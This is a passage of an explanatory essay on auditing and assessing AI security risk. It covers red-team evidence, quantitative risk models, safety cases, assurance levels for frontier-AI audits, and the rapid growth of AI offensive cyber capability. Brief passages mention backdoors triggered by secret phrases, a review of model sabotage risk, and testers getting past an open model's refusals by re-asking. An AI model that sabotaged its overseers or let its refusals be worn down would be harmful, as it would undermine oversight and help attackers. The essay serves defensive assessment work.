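Minimum rules have the opposite fault, because one mistaken score can make a good system fail. Suppose an assessor rates a sound chatbot on NIST's seven characteristics, and each rating has a 10% chance of wrongly falling below the minimum. If the errors are independent, the chatbot has a 52% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.9⁷). It therefore makes sense to set minimums only for weaknesses that would be unacceptable on their own, and to use weights to rank the systems that pass. The managers should also settle the weights and minimums before they see any scores, so that they can't pick weights that favour a supplier they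 already like.

Even with sensible weights, a score of 4.5 isn't an estimate of any real quantity, so the managers can't use it to work out how likely a break-in is or how much they would learn from another test.

### Updating a probability

Bayes' theorem gives a way to do this. Suppose that 30% of chatbots from mature organisations have a serious flaw, compared with 60% from immature ones. A strong red team finds an existing flaw 80% of the time, and a weak one finds it 30% of the time. Neither team reports flaws that don't exist. These figures are invented. The calculation is the one the administrator used when she found no reports of poisoned chatbots, with the chance that the testers miss a flaw in place of the chance that an attack goes unreported. It gives these chances that the chatbot has a serious flaw:

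| | Before the test | After a clean test by a weak team | After a clean test by a strong team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature organisation | 30% | 23% | 8% |
| Immature organisation | 60% | 51% | 23% |

The mature organisation with the weak test and the immature one with the strong test end up in the same place:

- Mature, weak test: (0.30 × 0.70) ÷ (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70) ≈ 23%
- Immature, strong test: (0.60 × 0.20) ÷ (0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40) ≈ 23%

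A good test or a good maturity rating can therefore make up for weakness in the other. All four organisations could truthfully announce that a red team had found no serious flaws, but their chances of having one range from 8% to 51%.

The two organisations at 23% should probably do different things next. The mature one can still hire a strong red team. If that team also finds nothing, and its misses are independent of the first team's, the chance of a flaw falls to about 6%. The immature one has already had a strong test, and a second strong team might well miss the same things, so its managers may do better to spend the money on improving its practices.

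Nobody knows the real figures. Research on computer security suggests that better practices reduce incidents, but it doesn't provide the share of AI systems with a serious flaw at each level of maturity. If the prior chance of a serious flaw in a mature organisation's system could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, the chance after a clean but weak test could be from 7% to 41%. The detection rate is easier to measure, because the shop can plant known flaws in a copy of the chatbot and count how many the testers find.

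The inputs may also depend on each other. A mature organisation has probably fixed its obvious flaws, so any that remain are harder to find. If a strong team would catch only 60% of them, the chance of a flaw after a clean test is 15%, nearly twice the 8% in the table. The assessor also has to avoid counting a red-team result twice, once in the maturity rating and again in the update.

### Estimating the harm

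The chance of a flaw leaves out how often anyone would exploit it and how much damage they would do. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a paper from the non-profit SaferAI, propose a way to estimate both. In a companion paper, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack in which the attackers use AI. They calculate the harm from each kind as a product of four factors:

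Expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

For example, if 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed and each success costs $200,000, the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI lets each gang make 30 attempts and raises the success rate to 8%, the expected damage rises to $48 million. This product has real units, unlike the one in *AI_TAF*, so doubling a factor doubles the expected damage.

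An attacker has to complete several steps, such as getting in and spreading through the network, so the chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step. If each of five steps succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time. Small improvements compound, so if AI raises each step to 90%, the attack succeeds 59% of the time.

The SaferAI models cover harm that people do with AI, whereas the shop worries about harm to its chatbot and customers. But the same four factors would work for the shop. Threat information helps to estimate the number of attackers and attempts, while attacker ratings and red-team results help to estimate the chance of success. Maturity affects both that chance and the amount of damage, since a team that notices an attack early can limit the damage. Murray and colleagues argue that building such a model is useful even before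 anyone adds numbers, because it shows how evaluations, red-team exercises and incident reports relate to actual harm.

Estimating the factors is the hard part. The researchers first estimated each factor without AI, from past incidents and crime statistics. They then asked experts how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks from two cybersecurity benchmarks. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. The experts then discussed and revised their answers. A computer repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and multiplied them, which produced a range of possible damage instead of a single figure.

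Human experts did this for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the others, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts, and one human expert reviewed its estimates. Where the two could be compared, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was more than ten times the model's.

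The results suggested that the AI of October 2025 increased expected damage in seven scenarios and reduced it in two. The reductions are partly an artefact, because the original estimates allowed for a small chance of enormous losses, while the language model often gave narrower ranges. If nine attacks in ten cost $1 million and the tenth costs $100 million, the average is $10.9 million, but an estimator who leaves out the tenth will say $1 million. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

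They publish the numbers anyway so that experts can see exactly where they disagree. This is an advantage over a rating such as "high", which two people can endorse while imagining very different things. Experts can also check numbers against what happens and improve them. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and damage doesn't rise, they can find out why.

A commenter in an online discussion of SaferAI's work, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, guessed that asking experts to estimate the outcome directly would work better than combining estimates of its parts. The reply conceded that relying on only two benchmarks was probably the main limitation, and that some experts had found the benchmark tasks irrelevant to the steps they were estimating. Researchers could test the commenter's guess by having one group of experts estimate next year's ransomware damage directly and another use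 the model, then comparing both estimates with the actual damage.

Regulators could in theory turn such estimates into limits. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses SaferAI's method to work towards limits on the expected harm from AI misuse, but finds the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a number. Evidence on catastrophic cyberattacks is also limited. *Threat Modeling*, a collection from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), includes a July 2026 report on attacks that would black out about 100 million Americans for roughly a week. Such an attack would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a power grid, so past attacks are little help in estimating its likelihood.

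### Arguing from separate claims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It doesn't require combining the inputs into a total. Nuclear power and aviation have used safety cases for years. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) shows how a developer could use one to argue that a model doesn't create unacceptable cyber risk because it isn't capable enough.

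Their main claim is too broad to test, so they split it into claims about known kinds of attack and claims about new ones. For known attacks, the developer describes specific dangers, such as a model that lets someone without technical training find weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer then tests the model on tasks that require the same skills.

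Nobody can write a test for a kind of attack that doesn't exist yet, so the claim about new attacks needs evidence that the developer monitors threats, has a written procedure for revising the safety case, and could respond effectively if a major risk appeared. Threat information and the maturity of the organisation support this claim, while test results support a different one. The main claim needs both, so even excellent test results can't make up for a developer ignoring new threats.

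The template records doubts in two ways. A *side-claim* states an assumption behind a step in the argument, for example that the test tasks are representative of real attacks. A *defeater* is a specific reason why a claim might be false despite the evidence. The developer attaches each defeater to the claim it casts doubt on, where a reader can see it. The developer can then fix the problem, find evidence that resolves the doubt, or leave it open for whoever makes the decision.

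This particular argument has aged quickly. HKMA noted in June 2026 that, according to AI companies and research institutes, frontier models can find and exploit previously unknown flaws on their own. The developer of such a model can't claim that it lacks dangerous cyber abilities and would have to argue instead that its safeguards work or that the model behaves well. The structure still applies, and a small organisation can use it too. The shop might argue that its chatbot is safe enough to handle orders for the next three months:

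| Claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can't get customers' data through the chat window | A red team failed in 300 attempts | All its messages were in English |
| The shop would notice poisoned conversations before retraining | The administrator checks a sample every month and passed a drill | Nobody does the check when she is on holiday |
| The likely attackers are no more capable than the red team | Logs and threat reports | An employee could edit the training data directly |

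The side-claim that these three claims cover every serious way the chatbot could fail is false, because nobody has looked at the suppliers' software. A weighted average would not show that omission, but a reader who goes through the argument has a fair chance of spotting it.

The main weakness is that the people who want to launch the system usually write the argument. They choose the claims and may not look very hard for doubts. It would help if someone else wrote the defeaters, ideally someone with nothing to gain from the launch. A long, well-organised document can also look more convincing than its evidence justifies.

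Some researchers attach probabilities to the claims, but Murray and colleagues point out that high confidence in the conclusion then requires extremely high confidence in every claim it depends on. If an argument needs ten independent claims and each is 95% certain, the conclusion is only 60% certain (0.95¹⁰). The claims are rarely independent, so the true figure could be as high as 95% if they all fail together, or as low as 50% if no two ever do. Goemans and colleagues avoid numbers for the overall risk because they think nobody can yet evaluate numerical thresholds reliably. SaferAI's researchers do publish numbers, but their position is similar because they don't want people to base decisions on the exact values.

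### Choosing a method

| Method | Data needed | Easiest way to game it | What a decision-maker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required maturity | Facts about the organisation, a review of its practices and, at higher risk, a test | Understate the inherent risk | Whether the organisation meets the standard, and which gaps to close |
| Weights and minimums | A score on each criterion and a set of priorities | Choose the weights after seeing the scores | Which option ranks first, and whether any has an unacceptable weakness |
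| Probability | Rates of flaws, detection, attacks and damage | Choose convenient values from a wide range | How likely or costly a failure is, and how much another test would help |
| Structured argument | Evidence for each claim, and people able to challenge it | Leave out a claim or a doubt | Why the system might be safe enough, and what could prove that wrong |

Required maturity is the easiest method to apply to many organisations, and a regulator can check some of its inputs, such as how many branches a bank has. It is also the hardest to dispute, which helps the regulator but is a disadvantage for an unusual organisation that the indicators don't fit. Probabilities need by far the most data. They are easy to manipulate when data are scarce, but an outsider can see the assumptions and substitute others. Checking a safety case takes more expertise, because the outsider has to notice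 what is missing.

The methods can also work together. A regulator could use inherent risk to decide which organisations need a full safety case. Murray and colleagues suggest using estimates from risk models as evidence in a safety case. Minimum scores work well alongside any of the other methods.

For the shop, a short argument like the one above is probably the best choice. The managers have almost no data on how often people attack chatbots, so a detailed model of expected damage would be mostly guesses. They can still use the probability calculation to decide whether a stronger red team is worth the money. They could also replace their rule about "very high" risks with a more specific rule that the chatbot doesn't handle orders while anyone has an unanswered doubt about whether it can leak a customer's address.

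## Can an outsider check the inputs?

The managers wrote the safety argument for their own chatbot, and the shop produced nearly all the evidence in it. The administrator answered the maturity questions, the managers chose the red team and told it what to attack, and the logs needed to detect an incident are on the shop's server. A customer or an insurer has to take all of this on trust. Organisations tend to overrate their own maturity, and even an honest one can hire a weak red team without realising.

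Outsiders are in much the same position with the largest AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how outsiders assessed frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) as of December 2025. Most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access. Companies that granted more access could influence the timing and scope of the assessment and whether the results were published, and their published reports sometimes didn't name the evaluator. Neither the companies nor the evaluators usually published a substantive threat model, so readers couldn't tell which attackers the testers had in mind.

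### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want independent experts to audit AI companies using confidential information. They propose that auditors use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to state how much confidence each audit deserves. The level describes how sure the auditor is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | Feasible (January 2026 estimate) |
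|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Tests for dangerous abilities, limited red teaming, interviews with key staff | Already |
| AAL-2: moderate | Months or more | Some of the internals of key systems, safety cases, decision records, information on past incidents | Repeating some of the company's own tests, extensive red teaming, interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026 |
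| AAL-3: high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages | Automated monitoring, review of major decisions as the company makes them | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections, hardware tests, rewards for whistleblowers | Possibly late 2027 |

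The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that somebody would soon invest heavily in the necessary technology. The levels differ in what an auditor can find:

| Level | Can detect | Can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out, staff who ignore the documented procedures, any deliberate concealment |
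| AAL-2 | Sloppy practices, cherry-picked test results | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Most concealment, major secret training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, tampering in the hardware supply chain |
| AAL-4 | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

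At AAL-1, auditors can carry out their own attacks, but they mostly rely on the company's own account of its maturity, and incident records aren't among the materials they typically see. At AAL-2, they can see those records. They can also see release checklists and logs of problems staff escalated to management, which help show whether people follow the written policies. AAL-2 is therefore the lowest level at which an outsider can properly check maturity, incident data and red-team results. None of the four level descriptions mentions checking how the company rated its likely attackers, although an auditor with the incident records could try.

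Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced systems. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits.

The paper proposes these levels as preliminary sketches. Nobody has shown that two auditors working at the same level would reach the same conclusion, though the paper suggests measuring this. Several of its co-authors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, and would benefit from more demand for audits. The scale is still useful because, without it, "an auditor found no serious problems" could describe three weeks of testing through a public interface or several years inside the company.

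### Judging a company by its best system

An audit can be right about the system it covers and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call it an *abstraction error* when someone judges the whole by one part, and they describe four ways this can happen.

*Portfolio blindness* means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system. AI companies also run research models, previews for partners and internal tools that have wider permissions than the public product. If one of a company's 20 systems is dangerous, an auditor who picks three at random will miss it 85% of the time (17/20). If the company picks the three, the auditor may never see the dangerous one.

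*Configuration drift* means the settings around a model no longer match the audited ones. If the shop's staff relax a content filter or let the chatbot issue refunds, the risk changes even though the model stays the same. The mismatch can also exist from the start, if the company gives the auditor a test version with stricter filters than customers get. At AAL-2, auditors compare statistical signatures of the models to confirm that the deployed model is the one they tested.

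Safe components can also form an unsafe system, which is one reason Sinha and colleagues want red teams to test more than the model. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still cause harm when other software lets it carry out a long series of actions.

The fourth error is *boundary mismatch*, where a company protects its public product well and its internal systems badly. A thief who steals a model's weights can run it without the product's filters, so an auditor would learn little about the risk of theft by checking those filters. Cathedral's route into Anthropic through suppliers' software is a similar case.

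Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should assess the whole company, including its models, systems, computing hardware and decision-making. Hardware matters partly because records of computing use can reveal a model that the company never mentioned. Auditing the whole company is a convincing way to address abstraction errors, but it spreads the auditors' time over far more material. A three-week audit of an entire company could easily be too shallow to find anything, so auditors with little time may do better to examine one system thoroughly and state plainly that they covered only that system.

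### When the model belongs to someone else

Many organisations couldn't give an auditor full access to their AI model even if they wanted to, because they don't control it. The assistant that helps journalists check facts uses Meta's Llama models, which run on servers belonging to another company, Groq. When Tsalapati and colleagues marked 15 of 24 recommended safeguards as not applicable, this dependence was the main reason. (Two of the entries are repeats, so the count is really 13 of 22.)

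The developers can recover most of these safeguards by managing their suppliers. For example, they can't secure Groq's servers themselves, but they can ask how Groq does it and make security a condition of the contract. They can apply some other safeguards in part, since they control their own database of fact-checks but not the data Meta used for training. According to the study, only a supplier's *attestation*, a formal statement that something is true, can close the remaining gaps, which concern the integrity of the training data and the model's bias and robustness.

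An outside assessor should question each exclusion. The study marks "apply modifications to inputs" as not applicable, but the developers could presumably alter or filter inputs before sending them to Groq. It also excludes adding the application to the organisation's wider plan for surviving cyberattacks, though doing so doesn't obviously require a supplier's permission.

The threat ratings depend partly on suppliers' assurances. The study estimates that two components will disclose data only once every five years, because Groq has "reasonable and appropriate" encryption and security. It puts leaks of the hosted models' internals at no more than once every ten years, because the provider limits and monitors use. It cites no audit for either claim. If Groq's protections are weaker than the assessors think, both ratings are too low, and the developers might not be able to tell from their own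 logs.

An attestation also has to come from the company that has the relevant information. Groq can state which version of Llama it runs and how it protects customers' data, but only Meta knows how it cleaned the training data. A useful attestation would include the model version, what the supplier checked and whether anyone independent had confirmed it.

Anyone can download Llama's weights, so an outsider can measure the model's bias and robustness on a copy. Testing won't fix a problem, and it could miss a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase, but it provides stronger evidence than the supplier's word. For a closed model, the best solution is probably one thorough audit of the supplier that all its customers can rely on. A $1 million audit split among 10,000 customers would cost each of them $100.

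### What a public summary can say

A full red-team report on the shop's chatbot might include the exact message that makes it reveal a customer's address. Publishing the report before the shop fixes the problem would give every reader a working attack. Publishing detailed threat information can also be risky because it may show attackers which of their methods the shop has noticed.

Companies also have commercial reasons to disclose little. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that a company which documents its system's limitations gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors information they can use against it. Voluntary disclosure can therefore put a more honest company at a disadvantage to a competitor that says little, and outsiders have limited reason to believe what it discloses because nobody has verified it.

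Brundage and colleagues suggest giving different readers different versions. The board, the relevant executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report. The public would get a summary of the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. Applied to the shop's four inputs, that might look like this:

| Input | Could be public | Should stay confidential |
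|---|---|---|
| Maturity | Who did the assessment, whether they saw evidence, the rating for each area | When nobody is watching the logs |
| Threats | The kinds of attack considered and the date of the evidence | Sources, and details of how the shop detects attacks |
| Attackers | The skill, time and budget that the defences should withstand | Evidence from open investigations |
| Red team | Who tested, for how long, with what access and on which version; how many serious weaknesses they found and how many remain | Working attacks and the location of unfixed weaknesses |

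Customers need to know that two serious weaknesses remain. Disclosing this could encourage attackers to look for the weaknesses, but attackers can't tell from the number alone where to start. The shop could publish more once it has fixed them, unless the same attack still works on other companies' chatbots.

The summary should also state what the auditor couldn't examine and why. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as in financial auditing. Otherwise a company could improve its report by hiding its worst records.

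Some information has to stay hidden from the company as well. If developers see an auditor's test questions, they can train the model to answer them and make the next result meaningless. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on these questions without consent. Auditors could also add marker text to the questions to help them find out later whether a model had been trained on them. Technology might eventually let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. OpenMined's PySyft software has done this in trials with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in real use.

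### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had no deadlines at first. In December the companies agreed on dates with the government's AI task force, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

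- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The pledges are still voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no set date to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, who would then begin as much as a month before the minimum standards are due. If the company writes those standards itself, the auditor may just confirm that the company follows its own rules.

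None of these commitments mentions threat information or red-team results. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the accord calls for outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the companies' controls work, but it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could therefore keep the promise by having an auditor attack its systems for months, and another by having an auditor read its policies and interview a few managers. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments and would gain from rules that favour accredited assessors. But whether the criticism is right doesn't depend on who makes it, and the companies could answer it by publishing their auditors' names, scope and methods.

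In October the government's task force told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). That could make it harder for a company to keep an embarrassing incident secret, but it would help an auditor only if the auditor can see the reports.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The phrase "police yourselves" is slightly unfair because the accord requires an external auditor, and it will be more unfair if the auditors get deep access and can publish what they find.

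### The case for a certificate

Few customers will read even a short audit report. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that customers need a certificate, for which an independent body would verify how a system performs in the real world. They distinguish *responsible* AI, which concerns a company's internal processes, from *trustworthy* AI, which concerns outcomes that outsiders can verify.

Their economic argument draws on George Akerlof's "market for lemons" (American slang for bad used cars). Suppose a carefully tested chatbot is worth £1,000 a month to a shop and a carelessly tested one £400. If half the chatbots on sale are carefully tested and shops can't tell which, they will pay up to about £700 for either. A careful supplier whose costs are £800 then has to leave the market or cut its testing. A reliable certificate would let it charge up to £1,000.

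Investors appear to have the same difficulty. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 people working in venture capital. In it, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 27% thought their firm had expertise in the subject, and 14% rated their ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small and measures opinions, so it doesn't show that responsible companies make more money.

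The paper also compares existing AI governance schemes with certification in healthcare, sustainability and security. None of the AI schemes combines minimum governance standards, independent evidence of good outcomes and a signal that buyers can recognise. For high-stakes uses, Papakonstantinou and colleagues want developers to show that a system both avoids harm and does good.

Outcomes are a poor guide to security, though, because a chatbot that nobody has attacked may have a perfect record and no effective defences. Certification should therefore also require red-team evidence, and the certificate should state which attackers the system should withstand. To assess evidence of benefit, the certifier also has to decide what to compare the system with. The shop's chatbot might look helpful compared with no customer service, but unhelpful compared with a person on the telephone.

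One existing product covers part of what the paper calls for. Desai describes a joint offering from AICPA, an American accountants' body, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reviews a service provider's controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. A buyer would get evidence about both the organisation and its system, which is more than either a maturity score or a red-team report provides.

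### Cost, independence and box-ticking

Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. The companies in the White House accord can afford this, but a small shop can't. Desai warns that if smaller developers can't afford assurance, much of the market will go without it. The shop could instead pay an outsider for a day or two to read the incident log, repeat some of the red team's attacks and watch the administrator run a drill. That would cover far less than an AAL-1 audit, but it would test the claims customers rely on most.

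Independence may be harder to secure. An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may still go easy on a client in the hope of more work. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no shares in the companies they audit, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and those companies, and a strict separation between auditing and consulting. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they assess. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor.

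Some of the usual rules on auditor independence are hard to apply because there are so few frontier AI companies. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees can count as a threat to its independence. A firm that audited all six companies in the accord for equal fees, and had no other clients, would get about 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that the threshold for AI might have to be higher. Many people with the right skills own shares in AI companies, so excluding them all could leave too few auditors. Those who remain may refuse to audit the riskiest systems, because a lawsuit could cost them far more than the fee.

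The remaining objection is that audits turn into box-ticking. Companies will aim to satisfy rigid criteria instead of reducing the risk, much as hospitals could adopt security practices without changing how staff worked. Looser criteria let companies look for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose fixed goals with methods that change as AI does, and they want auditors to be able to choose their own tests and widen the scope when they find something worrying.

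They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one the US created for financial auditing after the Enron scandal. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Repeating audits is probably the best protection against box-ticking, because a second team can reveal serious weaknesses that the first team missed, however complete the first team's paperwork was. Repeating one audit in ten at the original price would raise the total cost of auditing by only 10%.

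## How long does an assessment stay valid?

A second team can confirm an audit only if it examines the same thing as the first. The shop's red team tested the March version of the chatbot. By December, the supplier may have replaced the model, the managers may have relaxed the content filter, and an attack that took an expert a week in March may be available as a free download. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

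### What changes, and how fast

The organisation usually changes slowest. How a company approves releases or handles incidents may stay much the same for years, although a small team can change overnight. The shop's maturity rating, for example, describes one administrator and will no longer apply once she resigns.

The system's configuration can change several times a day, and a supplier can change it without telling the shop. Even the model's name doesn't fully identify what the testers attacked, because different versions can share it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks that a model has to attack step by step. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one range in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that range before, including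 the earlier version.

Attackers often improve in jumps, when somebody publishes a technique or releases a better model. The shop can't slow this improvement and won't see it in its own logs until someone attacks.

Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the frequency of reviews to how quickly things change. Governance, safety culture and incident response change slowly, so they would get a thorough review once or twice a year. Each release, new round of training or serious incident would trigger its own review. Automated monitoring would cover what changes constantly, such as settings and how people use the system, and would alert someone when the system departs from what the auditors approved.

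Their examples all concern the company, its systems and its users, so an assessor has to consider attackers as well. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a technical report from an industry group of AI developers, recommends updating threat models continuously with threat intelligence, capability tests, security research and incident reports. It also recommends stating each threat model's assumptions, such as the tools and skills an attack requires. Without stated assumptions, assessors can't tell which new information matters.

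### Conditions that end a finding

A *validity condition* is a stated assumption that must stay true for an assessment to remain valid. Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which somebody keeps a current record of these assumptions. When one changes materially, the certificate is flagged or downgraded until an auditor has reviewed it. A simpler alternative is to give the certificate an expiry date.

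The shop's four inputs could carry conditions like these:

| Input | The finding holds while | It lapses if |
|---|---|---|
| Maturity | The same administrator runs the chatbot and checks a sample of conversations every month | She leaves, or misses a check |
| Threats | The chatbot reads only customers' messages and the shop's own records | The managers let it read web pages or incoming email |
| Attackers | The easiest known attack still takes a competent person at least 20 hours | Somebody publishes a tool that does it in one |
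| Red team | The model, filter, permissions and question limit match the tested version | Any of them changes |

When a finding lapses, the old evidence no longer shows that the chatbot is safe, but the chatbot may still be safe. The managers can respond in proportion, perhaps by removing the chatbot's access to customer records for a few days while someone repeats the tests.

Brundage and colleagues point out that in other industries, organisations with an information security certificate have to maintain their controls continuously, and aviation organisations must apply to amend their approval if changes mean they no longer meet its requirements. But AI systems change far more often, and there's no agreement on how big a change should require a new certification. If every edit required one, the certificate would hardly ever be valid, but if only a new model did, managers could let the chatbot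 issue refunds without a new assessment.

The shop could sort changes by what they allow the chatbot to do. New access to data or tools would require a fresh test before launch, a new model would require a rerun of all the old attacks, and an edit to the greeting would only need a log entry. Small edits can have unexpected effects, so the shop could also run 20 automated attacks every night. If an edit creates a weakness that works on 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, one night's attacks would have an 18% chance of finding it and two weeks' worth would have a 94% chance (1 − 0.99²⁸⁰).

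The condition about attackers is the hardest to monitor because the evidence is outside the shop. It therefore also needs an expiry date, which should depend on how fast attackers are improving.

### How fast AI is improving attackers

AISI measures models' cybersecurity capabilities with *time horizons*. It finds or estimates how long each task in a set of cybersecurity tasks would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. Mythos Preview later completed all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt.

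In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and in April Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. Other estimates are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate of 5.7 months from Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm that tested ten security professionals for comparison. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software engineering results.

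| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's software tasks, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

These figures are rough. AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of its tasks and estimated the rest. It also limits how much text a model may process on each task, so the results understate what the model could do with a higher limit. But the February estimate would have stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model had been left out, so the trend doesn't depend on one unusual result.

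The most recent evidence comes from a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that all three models came out between July and November, and that GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per solution was $168. At that price, the $1,000 budget RAND assigns to an amateur, its lowest class of attacker, would pay for about six solutions.

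AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so an amateur couldn't have bought access to models in this state. The range also had no security team to notice the attack, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The test shows that models can get through a fairly well-built but undefended network, not how they would do against an alert defender.

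Safeguards on the leading models protect defenders for only a limited time, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, soon catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. One of the open models it tested, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got around this by asking again a few times. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that an open model whose weights were released in November matched a closed model from June. An assessor who assumes that a developer's safeguards will keep a capability away from criminals should therefore expect that assumption to fail within months.

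Attackers already use AI in real attacks, as in the breach of Mexican government infrastructure that MITRE catalogued. But one campaign isn't enough to tell whether real attackers are improving as quickly as the test results are.

### What happens to last year's rating

Suppose an attack on the shop's chatbot took 40 expert hours in January, and the assessor rated the chatbot safe against an attacker who could spare 20. If the effort halves every six months, the attack takes 20 hours in July and 10 the following January. The rating fails in July, although nobody at the shop has changed anything. More generally:

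Months until the rating fails = halving time × log₂(effort needed now ÷ effort the attacker can spare)

With a halving time of 4.7 months, the rating would fail before the end of May, and the attack would take about seven hours by the following January. With a halving time of eight months, the rating would last until September. A bigger margin would make it last longer, but each doubling of the effort the attack requires at the start adds only one halving time. If the attack needed 160 hours at the start, the chatbot would stay safe for 18 months instead of six.

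The halving time is an assumption, because AISI measures the length of task a model can complete, not the work left for a human attacker. That work could fall much more suddenly. The attacker still needs an expert as long as the model gets stuck halfway, but once the model can finish alone, the human effort may drop from many hours to a few minutes.

Some defences will last longer than this calculation suggests. Under the shop's question limit, a rival copying the chatbot through one account would still need 20 days, however capable its software is. A defence that relies on an attack being hard to devise is likely to weaken much sooner. Defenders can also use the same models to find and repair flaws, so a rating could improve if the shop repairs its flaws before attackers find them.

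A claim that a system withstands one of RAND's attacker classes also needs a date for the attacker's tools, because a $10,000 budget buys more capability each year.

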